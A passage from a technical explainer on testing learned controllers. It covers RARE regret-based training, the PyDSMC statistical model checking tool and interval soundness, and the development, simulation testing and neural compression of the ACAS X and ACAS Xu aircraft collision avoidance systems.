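Even if training had stopped there, picking the version with the highest score would tend to give an overestimate of its success rate. Suppose engineers save ten versions of a network, measure each with 738 runs and keep the one that scores highest. If all ten really reach the goal 80% of the time, the best score will be about 82% on average. The 95% confidence level no longer applies to that score, for the same reason that it doesn't apply to the worst cell picked from a heat map.

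Fresh runs solve this problem because their random draws had no influence on which network the engineers chose. But if the engineers dislike the result and retrain, those runs have influenced the next network, which then needs new ones. The same applies to any network that engineers retrain after measuring it, such as the aircraft-taxiing network discussed later.

Fresh runs can still miss the same problems as the tuning. In these experiments, the tuning and the fresh runs both started the car at rest in the same cells, so neither would show whether the network had improved only from a standstill.

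### RARE: practising from saved states

Evaluation stages work only if the task can start in many different places, but in a normal race every car starts on the start line. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limitation with a method called RARE.

During practice, RARE saves states the car passes through if they are new to the network, or if the network's estimate of future reward jumps from one step to the next, a sign that the estimate is wrong. Before each evaluation stage, it reduces this archive to a fixed size (151 states on Maze), keeping states that differ from one another. It then measures the network from each saved state and from the start line. Later practice drives can begin at any of these states because the simulator can restore them. The saved states include the car's speed,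 so the network can practise entering a corner fast.

RARE also changes how the weak spots get their weight. On a slippery track, a low goal probability doesn't always mean bad driving, because even a perfect driver would often crash there. RARE therefore replaces 1 − E with an estimate of the regret, which is the gap between the best achievable value and the current one:

R(s) = E_best(s) − E(s)

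Suppose the car reaches the goal with probability 0.40 from a narrow alley and 0.70 from a wide bend, while the best achievable probabilities are 0.45 and 0.95. Weighting by 1 − E gives the alley twice as much practice as the bend (0.60 against 0.30), but weighting by regret, the gap between the best achievable probability and the current one, gives the bend five times as much as the alley (0.25 against 0.05).

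The best achievable value is unknown, so RARE uses the best value measured for a similar state in earlier stages, or 1 if there is none. If the network has always driven badly in some area, its best past value there is low, so the estimated regret is near zero. Training then moves elsewhere, even though a better policy might do well in that area. As before, a constant ε_p of 0.2 keeps some training there.

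On an example map where the car always starts in one corner, plain deep Q-learning reached the goal with probability 0.50, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. Go-Explore is an older method that, like RARE, restarts from saved states, but it prefers the least visited ones. RARE also did better than the other methods on Maze and on a larger map called Hansen-bigger, but not on River. In a grid world with moving obstacles and a door to open, plain deep Q-learning never found the goal. Go-Explore did, and RARE did better than Go-Explore.

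These averages include only training runs in which the car reached the goal at all, so they don't show how often each method failed completely. The evidence for the regret formula itself is also limited. RARE did better with it than without it, but the group had designed the test map to show that difference.

In the Saarland University bachelor's thesis *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) tried RARE on simulated robots whose position, speed and steering vary continuously. The simulator could not restore saved states, so Scherer modified it. Scherer then added RARE to two widely used training methods, PPO and SAC, and compared the results with those of the plain versions.

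In one task a robot had to drive around a circle as fast as possible, and Scherer trained each version five times. With a car-like robot and two walls, plain PPO had a slightly higher average survival probability than RARE, but its results varied more between trainings, with a standard deviation of 0.22 against 0.06 for RARE. With a simpler robot and four walls, plain SAC survived practically every run, and both RARE versions did considerably worse. In a second task, where robots drove to a series of goals, Scherer had time for only one training per version and measured survival with a margin of 0.1, so many of the differences could be chance. Scherer concludes that RARE is a viable way to improve safety in continuous control. The results show that it sometimes helps there, but they don't show a reliable gain.

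### PyDSMC: checking a network without a formal model

The original Racetrack analysis required a formal model of the game, and most AI researchers don't have such a model for their simulators. Their simulators usually have the Gymnasium interface, a standard set of commands in which "reset" begins a new run and "step" carries out one action and returns the new observation and reward. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does statistical model checking with any simulator that has this interface. An earlier tool, MoGym, let AI training programs use formal models through the same interface, but somebody still had to write the formal model.

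The researchers built PyDSMC partly because many papers judge a network only by its training curve. They trained networks on Racetrack and on a grid world, and after every training step they measured the current network with separate runs. The training curve was mostly outside the confidence interval of the separate measurement and peaked at a different time. The network from the peak of the training curve performed substantially worse than the best version.

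The training curve is misleading because the network takes some random actions to explore during training, and because it keeps changing while the program averages its results, often over few runs. Plotting the range of ten trainings, as some papers do, did not help. The researchers found cases where the curve was accurate, but they say these were rare and that they had to search for them. Scherer's thesis picked the saved version of each network with the highest training reward, a practice the researchers warn against, and only then measured it properly. The measurements are still valid for those versions, but better versions may have been available.

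The researchers then used PyDSMC on eight simulators. Three of them involve steering something to a goal. In Minigrid, an agent crosses a grid with three moving obstacles. In MountainCar, a car has to get out of a valley. ProcGrid Traffic Gym extends Racetrack with randomly generated tracks and optional ice, sand and traffic.

| Simulator | Measurement | Mean | 95% interval | Runs needed | Time for the whole evaluation |
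|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | Goal reached | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.49 | 2,000 | 45 minutes |
| Minigrid | Collision | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 | 1,000 | |
| Minigrid | Return | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 153,000 | |
| MountainCar | Goal reached | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.0 | 1,000 | 3 minutes |
| MountainCar | Return | 95.12 | 92.78 to 97.53 | 31,000 | |
| Traffic | Goal reached | 0.84 | 0.84 to 0.85 | 1,000 | 2 minutes |
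| Traffic | Crash into a wall | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.09 | 1,000 | |
| Traffic | Return | 208.79 | 203.56 to 214.0 | 23,000 | |

The returns here are undiscounted, so later rewards count in full. They needed many more runs partly because their margin was 2.5% of the mean. For Minigrid that is about 0.006, while the margin for reaching the goal was 0.025. The table shows how many runs each measurement needed to reach its margin. The tool continued until the slowest measurement had finished, and judging by their widths, the intervals use all of those runs.

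### Sound and unsound intervals

A 95% interval is sound if it contains the true value at least 95% of the time for every distribution it is meant for. Many popular methods achieve this only on average or with a very large number of runs. PyDSMC offers both kinds and chooses a method according to what each run produces:

| Result of each run | Standard method | Sound method |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | Normal interval or Chow-Robbins | Clopper-Pearson, or EBStop if the margin is a percentage |
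| A number within known limits | Student's t | Hoeffding, DKW or EBStop |
| A number without known limits | Student's t | None |

The choice also depends on whether the tester fixes the number of runs or the margin. PyDSMC uses the standard methods unless the user asks for sound ones. In the three evaluations above, the researchers asked for a sound method only for the returns.

The MountainCar result shows what can go wrong with a standard method. A normal interval extends from the mean by

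z · s / √k

in both directions, where k is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of the results, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If every run succeeds, s is zero and so is the width of the interval. Ten successful runs would already give an interval from 1.0 to 1.0, although the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is then only 0.69. After 1,000 successful runs, when PyDSMC accepted the MountainCar estimate, the exact lower limit is about 0.996.

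The error is harmless here because the full evaluation had about 80,000 runs. If none of them failed, the exact lower limit is about 0.99995. But a vehicle that fails on average once in 1,000 drives has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test drives without a failure. The normal method would then give an interval from 1.0 to 1.0, which does not contain the true success rate of 0.999. The method is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time, but in this case it is wrong at least 37% of the time.

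Sound methods give wider intervals, especially when the possible results cover a wide range. The researchers ran 10,000 games of the video game Breakout, where scores range from 0 to 864, and found a mean of 25.81. The sound DKW interval goes from 24.84 to 37.54, while a Student's t interval would extend only about 0.3 points on each side of the mean. The DKW upper limit is so high because we cannot rule out from 10,000 games that slightly more than 1% of all games end with the maximum score. If a result has no maximum, a single extremely rare value could change the mean by any amount, so no sound method exists for such results without further assumptions.

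A guarantee that relies on a range also fails if the range is wrong. For the traffic simulator, Gros and colleagues state that the return lies between −100 and 150, yet they report a mean of 208.79. The mean is plausible and the stated range is wrong, because a car can earn up to 100 points for subgoals along the track and another 150 at the goal, for a maximum of 250.

For results between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample-size bound (b − a)² times the one for success rates. For a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence, the stated range gives 4,612 runs, about half the 9,038 required with the correct range. The researchers used EBStop for this measurement. It depends mainly on the measured spread of the results and uses the range only for a correction that shrinks quickly as runs accumulate, so their interval is probably about right, although it no longer has a formal guarantee.

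### Safe because it stands still

The Minigrid agent had no collisions, to the precision reported, but it reached the goal in only 49% of runs. Runs lasted 112 steps on average, out of a maximum of 144. Gros and colleagues conclude that the agent often stands still until time runs out, much like the Racetrack cars that stopped or circled on Barto-big. The numbers fit this explanation. If the other 51% of runs lasted the full 144 steps, the successful ones took about 79 steps on average, which matches the reported return.

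In a more extreme comparison by Scherer, a car-like robot had to drive to a series of goals among obstacles, earning 5 points for each goal and losing 2.5 for a crash. The robot trained with plain PPO survived 85% of its runs, and the one trained with RARE survived only 36%. But the PPO robot's average score was 1.30, which works out to roughly one goal every three runs. The RARE robot averaged 5.58, or about 1.4 goals per run. Scherer thinks the PPO robot probably survived because it did so little. An engineer could not use either robot, because the PPO robot hardly moves and the RARE robot crashes in most runs.

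A collision rate is therefore useful only together with a measure of progress, as in the Racetrack specification "not crashed until goal". It also helps to report each kind of failure separately. In the traffic simulator, 84% of runs reached the goal, 8% ended in a wall, and the remaining 8% ended in some other way. It matters a great deal whether the cars in that last group ran out of time or hit another vehicle.

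## ACAS X: simulating millions of aircraft encounters

An airborne collision avoidance system is the last protection against a mid-air collision when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have failed. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if one is about to come too close, shows the pilots an advisory such as "climb" or "level off". Large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for decades. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, with MIT Lincoln Laboratory as a leading developer.

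The controller in ACAS X is a table of advisories rather than a neural network. A computer calculates the best advisory for every situation in advance by solving equations, although MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page by a Massachusetts computing centre, calls this machine learning. The developers tested the table by simulating millions of random encounters between aircraft. Researchers later tested neural versions in the same way, including networks trained to replace a table for unmanned aircraft (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

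### A table of scores

TCAS extends the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines and applies many hand-written rules. These rules are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

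ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, as Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain. A state contains the positions and velocities of the aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) has a very high cost. Issuing an advisory has a small cost, and so does reversing or strengthening one. The score of a state s is the lowest total cost that the system can expect from there on:

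J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · J(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The computer uses dynamic programming, starting at the moment of closest approach, where the collision states are known, and working backwards one time step at a time. For up to 10 million states, the computation took about 10 minutes on a single processor thread, and the table occupied about 300 MB.

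Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for an NMAC and 30 for an alert. Early in an encounter, the risk of an NMAC might be 0.2% without an alert and 0.01% with one. The expected penalty is then 20 points without an alert and 31 with one, so the system stays silent. If the risks later rise to 2% and 0.1%, the expected penalties become 200 and 40 points, so the system alerts. Raising the penalty for an alert would make the system alert later, and somewhat more encounters would end in an NMAC.

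In flight, the system repeats its calculation every second. Because the sensors are imperfect, it considers a set of weighted possible states and picks the advisory with the best weighted average score. Engineers who had worked on TCAS for years were surprised that ACAS X sometimes delays its alert when an intruder is at nearly the same altitude. It does this because a short wait may show which aircraft will end up higher, while an early guess could be wrong and require a reversal.

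### Where the encounters come from

Nobody has exact rules for how air traffic behaves, as the Racetrack researchers had for their game, so Lincoln Laboratory estimated them from radar recordings. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes a model based on 427,367 recorded encounters. The first US model, from the 1980s, used 1,683 encounters and covered only vertical motion.

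The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables that describe how a situation changes from one time step to the next. In one version, the next vertical rate depends on the current vertical rate, the altitude layer and the class of airspace. A program fills in the table by counting how often each change occurs in recorded flights. If 950 of 1,000 aircraft flying level in a certain kind of airspace were still level at the next step, 30 had begun to climb and 20 had begun to descend, the probabilities are 95%, 3% and 2%. Drawing repeatedly from the tables produces a new flight path that resembles the recorded ones.

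The researchers also had to decide which variables to link. A model with too few links misses real patterns, such as the connection between turning and climbing, but with too many links there isn't enough data to fill the tables. They scored each network based on how likely it was to have produced the radar data. For one model, the best network had 9,296 parameters, while a network with every link would have needed 7,651,840.

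Lincoln Laboratory built separate models for two situations:

- In a correlated encounter, both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. A controller has probably already tried to separate them, so their movements are related. The model draws both paths together, including how closely the aircraft would pass each other.
- In an uncorrelated encounter, no controller has intervened. Examples are two private pilots navigating by sight, or an intruder without a transponder. The model draws each path independently.

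Treating a correlated encounter as uncorrelated would ignore the air traffic controller's instructions, which may have turned one aircraft away or brought both into the same altitude band.

### One simulated encounter

Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues show one encounter drawn from the uncorrelated model. One aircraft turns left and climbs from 2,100 to 2,900 feet while the other descends and makes a 270-degree right turn. After about 200 seconds they pass each other about 100 feet apart vertically and 460 feet horizontally. The standard definition of an NMAC is a simultaneous separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so this encounter is on the boundary.

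To test a collision avoidance system, the simulator simulates such an encounter with the system on board. At each step it moves both aircraft, adds random errors to the measured positions and passes them to the system. If the system issues an advisory, a pilot model determines when and how strongly the pilot responds. The aircraft then leaves its original path, which changes the next measurements and possibly the next advisory. At the end, the simulator records whether an NMAC occurred and which advisories the pilots received.

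The pilot's delay can decide the outcome. TCAS assumes that pilots respond after 5 seconds and then accelerate vertically at a quarter of the force of gravity. For an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, that gives the following gain in altitude by the time of closest approach:

| Advisory issued | Pilot responds after 5 seconds | Pilot responds after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds before closest approach | 461 feet | 286 feet |
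| 15 seconds before closest approach | 211 feet | 36 feet |

If both aircraft start at the same altitude and would pass within 500 feet horizontally, only a late advisory combined with a slow pilot response leads to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Sensor errors can cause the same failure by delaying the advisory, or can make the system choose the wrong direction.

Some pilots don't follow the advisory at all. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS advisory to climb. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out that a table optimised for one fixed response can be less safe when pilots respond differently. The ACAS X developers therefore computed the table using a model that assigns some probability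 to a wide range of pilot response delays.

### The risk ratio and its interval

The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) / P(NMAC without the system)

A ratio of 0.05 means that the system leaves 5% of the original risk. The remaining NMACs are either unresolved, meaning they would have happened even without the system, or induced, meaning they happen only because the system told a pilot to manoeuvre.

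Suppose testers simulate a million encounters and get 10,000 NMACs without the system. They fly the same encounters again with the system and get 150, of which 70 are unresolved and 80 induced. The risk ratio is 1.5%. With a for the smaller count and b for the larger one, an approximate 95% interval is

(a / b) · exp(± 1.96 · √(1/a + 1/b))

which gives 1.28% to 1.76%. The interval isn't sound in the strict sense, because the formula is exact only in the limit of many NMACs. A sound alternative is to calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for each probability at 97.5% confidence and combine the extremes, which gives about 1.21% to 1.84%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 150 NMACs with the system. With only 10,000 encounters, the testers would expect one or two of these, far too few for a useful estimate.

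Simulating ordinary flights would be much less efficient. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives a rate for jet transports of about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. At that rate, seeing 150 collisions would take 15 billion simulated hours, or about 1,700 years on a processor that simulates flight a thousand times faster than real time. NMACs are more common than collisions, but still very rare. The simulations therefore start when two aircraft are already close. If there are λ encounters per flight hour, the risk per hour is λ times the probability of an NMAC in an encounter. The factor λ cancels out of the risk ratio, provided that the system doesn't change how often encounters happen.

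Even among encounters, most end safely without any help. Testers can use importance sampling to draw the dangerous ones more often and give each a smaller weight. In the example, they could divide encounters by how closely the aircraft would pass without the system:

| Without the system, the aircraft | Share in the model | Share drawn | Weight | NMACs with the system, per million runs | Weighted count |
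|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| have an NMAC | 1% | 20% | 0.05 | 1,400 | 70 |
| pass fairly close | 9% | 70% | 0.129 | 622 | 80 |
| pass far apart | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted total is still 150, but its 95% margin of error shrinks from about 24 to about 7. Ordinary sampling would require about eleven times as many runs to achieve the same improvement.

It would be a mistake to draw only encounters that end in an NMAC without the system, because the test would then miss every induced NMAC, more than half of the total here. The large weight in the last row is also a risk. A single NMAC there would raise the count by 9. (Methods that choose the shares automatically are more common in driving simulation.)

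The designers could reduce the risk ratio by alerting all the time, but pilots would soon ignore the advisories. The designers therefore also count alerts, especially disruptive ones, which require a climb or descent the pilot had not planned. They also count reversals, where the advisory changes from "climb" to "descend" or vice versa, and altitude crossings, where the pilot has to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude. Both can confuse pilots or make them distrust the system.

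### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe how the team produced nine versions of the table in fifteen months. For each version, the team ran the simulations, compared the results with TCAS, listed the weaknesses and changed the costs in the Markov decision process. The computer then calculated a new table.

The first version of ACAS X was safer than TCAS but had nearly five times as many reversals. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds, and the aircraft still came too close. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. In the first three versions, ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS but issued more disruptive climbs and descents. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical rates. Many climbs and descents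 then became "level off" or an instruction to limit vertical speed.

The safety results below for the ninth version come from millions of encounters drawn from the US model. The other results come from replays of more than 100,000 recorded encounters near busy airports.

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% | −59% |
| Induced part | 1.62% | 0.81% | −50% |
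| Unresolved part | 1.90% | 0.67% | −66% |
| All alerts | | | −50% or −59% |
| Disruptive alerts | | | −28% |
| Reversals | | | −65% or −68% |
| Altitude crossings | | | −53% |
| Strengthened advisories | | | +6% |

Holland and colleagues give two different figures each for alerts and reversals, and don't explain the difference. The TCAS figure for unresolved NMACs is probably a misprint for 1.98%, which would fit both the total and the stated improvement. Strengthened advisories became more common because ACAS X tends to start with the mildest advisory that seems safe and strengthen it if necessary.

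They report neither confidence intervals nor the number of NMACs behind the risk ratios. With millions of encounters, chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The choice of test conditions matters more. In the 2012 comparison by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the risk ratio was 8.96% for TCAS and 4.80% for an earlier ACAS X. The TCAS figure was about two and a half times the one reported a year later. The relative improvement was more stable, at 46% and 59%, although ACAS X itself had changed in between. (The 2012 article also mentions a 54% improvement in safety, but 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remained.)

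The alert counts probably favour ACAS X, because the recorded encounters all came from flights on which TCAS had issued an alert. They therefore leave out situations where only ACAS X would alert. The team partly compensated with separate models of normal procedures. It also used the same recordings for tuning and the final comparison, whereas the encounter model can generate new encounters for every test.

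In 2012, ACAS X issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because the developers had not included these approaches in the model used to compute the table. They then developed a separate table for them, called ACAS Xo.

### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation estimates how often a system fails, but it may take a very long time to produce a rare failure. In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues tested an ACAS X prototype with a program that instead searches for the most likely sequence of events leading to an NMAC (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*).

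The search is also a Markov decision process, but here the collision avoidance system is fixed and a learning program chooses the random disturbances, such as the pilots' manoeuvres. At each step the program receives a reward of ln p, where p is the probability of the disturbance it chose. If the run ends without an NMAC, it also receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The penalty steers the search towards NMACs, and the logarithms favour likely ones, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. One disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores −6.9, which is better than the total of −9.2 for two disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 100.

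The program only needs to control the simulator's random numbers, and doesn't need access to the inside of the collision avoidance system. Lee and colleagues found NMACs in encounters with one intruder and with several. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude while the pilots were still reacting to an advisory. In others, a fast turn sharply reduced the time left before closest approach. With the same amount of computation, the search found more NMACs than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more likely to occur. In 2020 the group described a version that looks for encounters in which one system fails and another doesn't, which helps engineers find situations where a new system is worse than the old one.

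Adaptive stress testing can't provide a failure rate. Suppose one system has a single failing sequence with a probability of one in a million, and another has a million failing sequences with a probability of one in a billion each. The search would find a more probable failure in the first system, but the second fails a thousand times as often. Finding no failures doesn't prove a system is safe either, since the search may have missed them. The examples are most useful to engineers who want to see how a failure develops, and random simulation is still needed to judge how much it matters.

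### When the traffic changes

An encounter model describes the traffic at the time of the recordings. The 2008 model uses data from December 2007 to August 2008. Since then, drones have become common, and many aircraft now broadcast their position from satellite navigation. A risk ratio based on old traffic may no longer apply, even if the collision avoidance system hasn't changed.

Suppose the risk ratio is 1% in encounters with airliners and 20% in encounters with drones, and that both kinds are equally dangerous without the system. If drones account for 10% of encounters, the overall ratio is 2.9%. If their share grows to 40%, the overall ratio rises to 8.6%.

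In that example, the testers don't need new simulations if they have reported the risk ratios separately, because they can combine those ratios with the new shares. Aircraft that move in ways the model has never produced are harder to deal with. Kochenderfer and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2008 and proposed two remedies. One is to refit the model to new radar data, which requires no change to the method. The other is to write a provisional model of a new aircraft from its performance limits, planned routes and a few test flights, and add it to the existing model. This allows testing before the aircraft enters service, but the results depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check against real traffic.

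Testing with a second encounter model shows how much the results depend on the first. Holland and colleagues used a European model for this. Stress tests also help because they include encounters more extreme than any in the recordings.

### Which variants are in use

By 2026 ACAS X had five main variants:

| Variant | Intended use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Xa | Airliners and other large aircraft | Standard since 2018, revised in 2023 |
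| Xo | Special procedures such as parallel approaches | Same standard as Xa |
| Xu | Larger unmanned aircraft | Standard since 2020 |
| sXu | Small drones | Standard since 2022 |
| Xr | Helicopters | Draft in 2026 |

The US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly developed the standards for Xa, Xo and Xu. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments on the helicopter standard until May. Holland and colleagues listed a planned variant for light aircraft, Xp, in 2013, but the list in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-355* (2026) omits it.

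Only Xa is approved to replace TCAS on airliners. ICAO, the UN's aviation organisation, accepted it in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows large aircraft in European airspace to carry either system.

It is less clear how many airliners fly with Xa. The International Federation of Airworthiness writes that Xa is already replacing TCAS as airlines renew their avionics. According to undated FAA slides, no manufacturer had obtained or applied for US certification, but the slides may be older than the Federation's statement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) still describes ACAS X as a future system too large for current avionics, but its main example is the table for Xu, which is much larger than the 300 MB table of 2012.

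Most airliners probably still carry TCAS. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington. The jet's TCAS worked as designed but issued no advisory to climb or descend, because TCAS suppresses these at low altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that ACAS Xa would have given better alerts. It has since recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft and as a retrofit on existing ones that must carry TCAS.

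## ACAS Xu: replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant for larger unmanned aircraft, can tell an aircraft to turn as well as to climb or descend. Turn advisories need a much larger table because it must include the distance between the aircraft, their directions and both speeds. For climb and descent advisories, the time until the aircraft pass each other can replace most of this horizontal geometry. The larger table did not fit on certified aircraft computers, so Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space.

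These networks are research prototypes. The ACAS X systems that regulators have accepted use dynamic programming (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025), and the certified ACAS Xu looks up its advisories in tables (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2026). The networks copy an early version of those tables. Researchers have studied the networks intensively because a set of 45 is public. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses that set to test a method that bounds the probability of an unsafe output.

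### From two gigabytes to two megabytes

The table covers seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of values, it holds a score for each of five advisories. These are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

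The original calculation produced hundreds of gigabytes of data. The developers reduced the number of grid points by a factor of 180, which left 120 million states with five scores each. At four bytes per score, that is 2.4 GB. Julian and colleagues estimate that the practical limit for older avionics is about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A neural network with six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB and differed from the table in only 2% of states.

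The choice of error function strongly affected how often the network agreed with the table. Suppose the table scores a left turn at −10 and a right turn at −11, where higher is better. A network that predicts −10.8 and −10.2 is off by 0.8 each time and picks the wrong turn, while one that predicts −9.2 and −11.8 is off by the same amounts but picks the correct turn. The usual squared error is the same for both networks. Julian and colleagues increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory or overestimating any other. The network matched the table's turn advisories in 72–74% of states with ordinary squared error and in 90–94% with the new penalty.

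The network has to output a score for each advisory rather than just name the best one, because ACAS Xu needs the scores for its weighted averages and for combining its advice when there are several intruders.

The single network was too slow. One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but with up to 30 intruders the system may need hundreds of evaluations every second on much older hardware. Altogether, the network took 50 times as long as the table. The team replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Only one has to run for each state, and the system became 3% faster than the table. Each small network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The public networks, which *Reluplex* (2017) describes, have 50 neurons per layer.

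### Ten million encounters

Julian and colleagues tested the networks in the closed loop, with noisy sensors and encounters drawn from statistical models of real flights. They first simulated 1.5 million encounters with the single large network. The probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network. The network also alerted slightly less often (in 53% of encounters, against 55% with the table) and reversed its advice slightly less often.

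The team then revised the table to reduce split advisories, in which the system reports "clear of conflict" too early and has to alert again. They compared the revised table with three successive versions of the 45 networks in 10 million encounters:

| Version | NMACs per 10 million encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
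| First set of networks | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Penalty calculated separately | 1,564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Training includes in-flight adjustments | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first set of networks had 25% more NMACs than the table. To find out why, the team plotted the scores and found a band where the networks fitted badly. The table penalises "clear of conflict" if the system has already ordered a turn and the aircraft would still pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight. At the edge of that band, far from the intruder, the score drops abruptly from about 0 to −15 or lower. A small network represents a continuous function and cannot easily reproduce this drop, and fitting it also made the networks less accurate elsewhere.

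The remedy was to take the penalty out of the training data and calculate it in flight. If the intruder's relative position is (x, y) and its relative velocity is (v_x, v_y), the time to closest approach is

t = −(x · v_x + y · v_y) / (v_x² + v_y²)

For an intruder 20,000 feet ahead and 3,000 feet to one side, closing at 1,000 feet per second, t is 20 seconds. The aircraft would then pass 3,000 feet apart, so the penalty applies. With this change, NMACs fell from 1,846 to 1,564.

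Reversals were still too frequent, and the training penalty was the cause. In flight, ACAS Xu adjusts the scores so that, for example, it doesn't end a strong turn too early. Suppose the table scores "clear of conflict" at −1 and a strong left turn at −3. An adjustment of −4 lowers "clear of conflict" to −5, so the turn continues. But the training penalty had made the networks exaggerate the gap between the best advisory and the rest. If a network's scores are −0.5 and −5 instead, the same adjustment lowers "clear of conflict" only to −4.5, which is still higher than −5, so the turn ends. The team retrained the networks using the advisory that is best after the adjustments, and reversals fell by more than a quarter.

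### Do the networks perform as well as the table?

Julian and colleagues conclude that the final networks outperform the table on everything except reversals, but 10 million encounters are too few to show this for NMACs. They report probabilities without confidence intervals. If every encounter counts equally, those probabilities correspond to 1,451 NMACs for the networks and 1,472 for the table. The ratio is 0.99, and the approximate formula used earlier for risk ratios gives a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.06, so the networks could have anywhere from 8% fewer NMACs than the table to 6% more. Confirming a true difference as small as the measured one would take roughly 260 million encounters.

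The data support the claim that the networks are not much worse than the table, which is what matters for replacing it. They also show clearly that the first set of networks was worse, since its interval runs from 1.17 to 1.34. The interval would be narrower if the team used the same encounters for both systems, and could be wider if it weighted some encounters more than others. The differences in the other columns are far too large to be chance. The final networks reverse their advice about 16% more often than the table and split it about 17% less often.

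The table and the networks could also have similar totals but fail in different encounters. If the networks avoided 300 of the table's NMACs and caused 279 new ones, the total would fall by 21, as it did here. Julian and colleagues show two encounters in which the network avoided an NMAC that the table did not, once by alerting seven seconds earlier and once by turning the other way. They attribute this to the network's smooth scores, whereas the table uses the nearest grid point. They don't show any encounters in which the network did worse.

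### Searching backwards from a collision

*Reluplex* describes a program that proves statements about single outputs. The program took about 11 hours to prove two properties for 42 of the public networks. Both properties rule out "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. Such a proof doesn't cover what happens over the following minute, so Bak and Tran analysed the whole control loop. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advisories immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Any system that is safe in reality should at least be safe under these conditions.

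Their method, backreachability, starts with the collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all collision states into small boxes. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, five previous advisories, and two cases for altitude, there are 1,267,200 boxes.
2. Take one box and run the motion backwards for one second. While the turn rate is fixed, the motion follows a linear formula, so the program can calculate exactly which states lead into the box.
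3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the network on each grid point. Keep only those where the network gives the advisory that step 2 assumed. If it does so at eight of nine grid points, for instance, the search continues from those eight.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no flight can end in that box. If one lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a complete flight from a permitted start to a collision.
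5. Replay that flight without rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, use a finer grid and search again.

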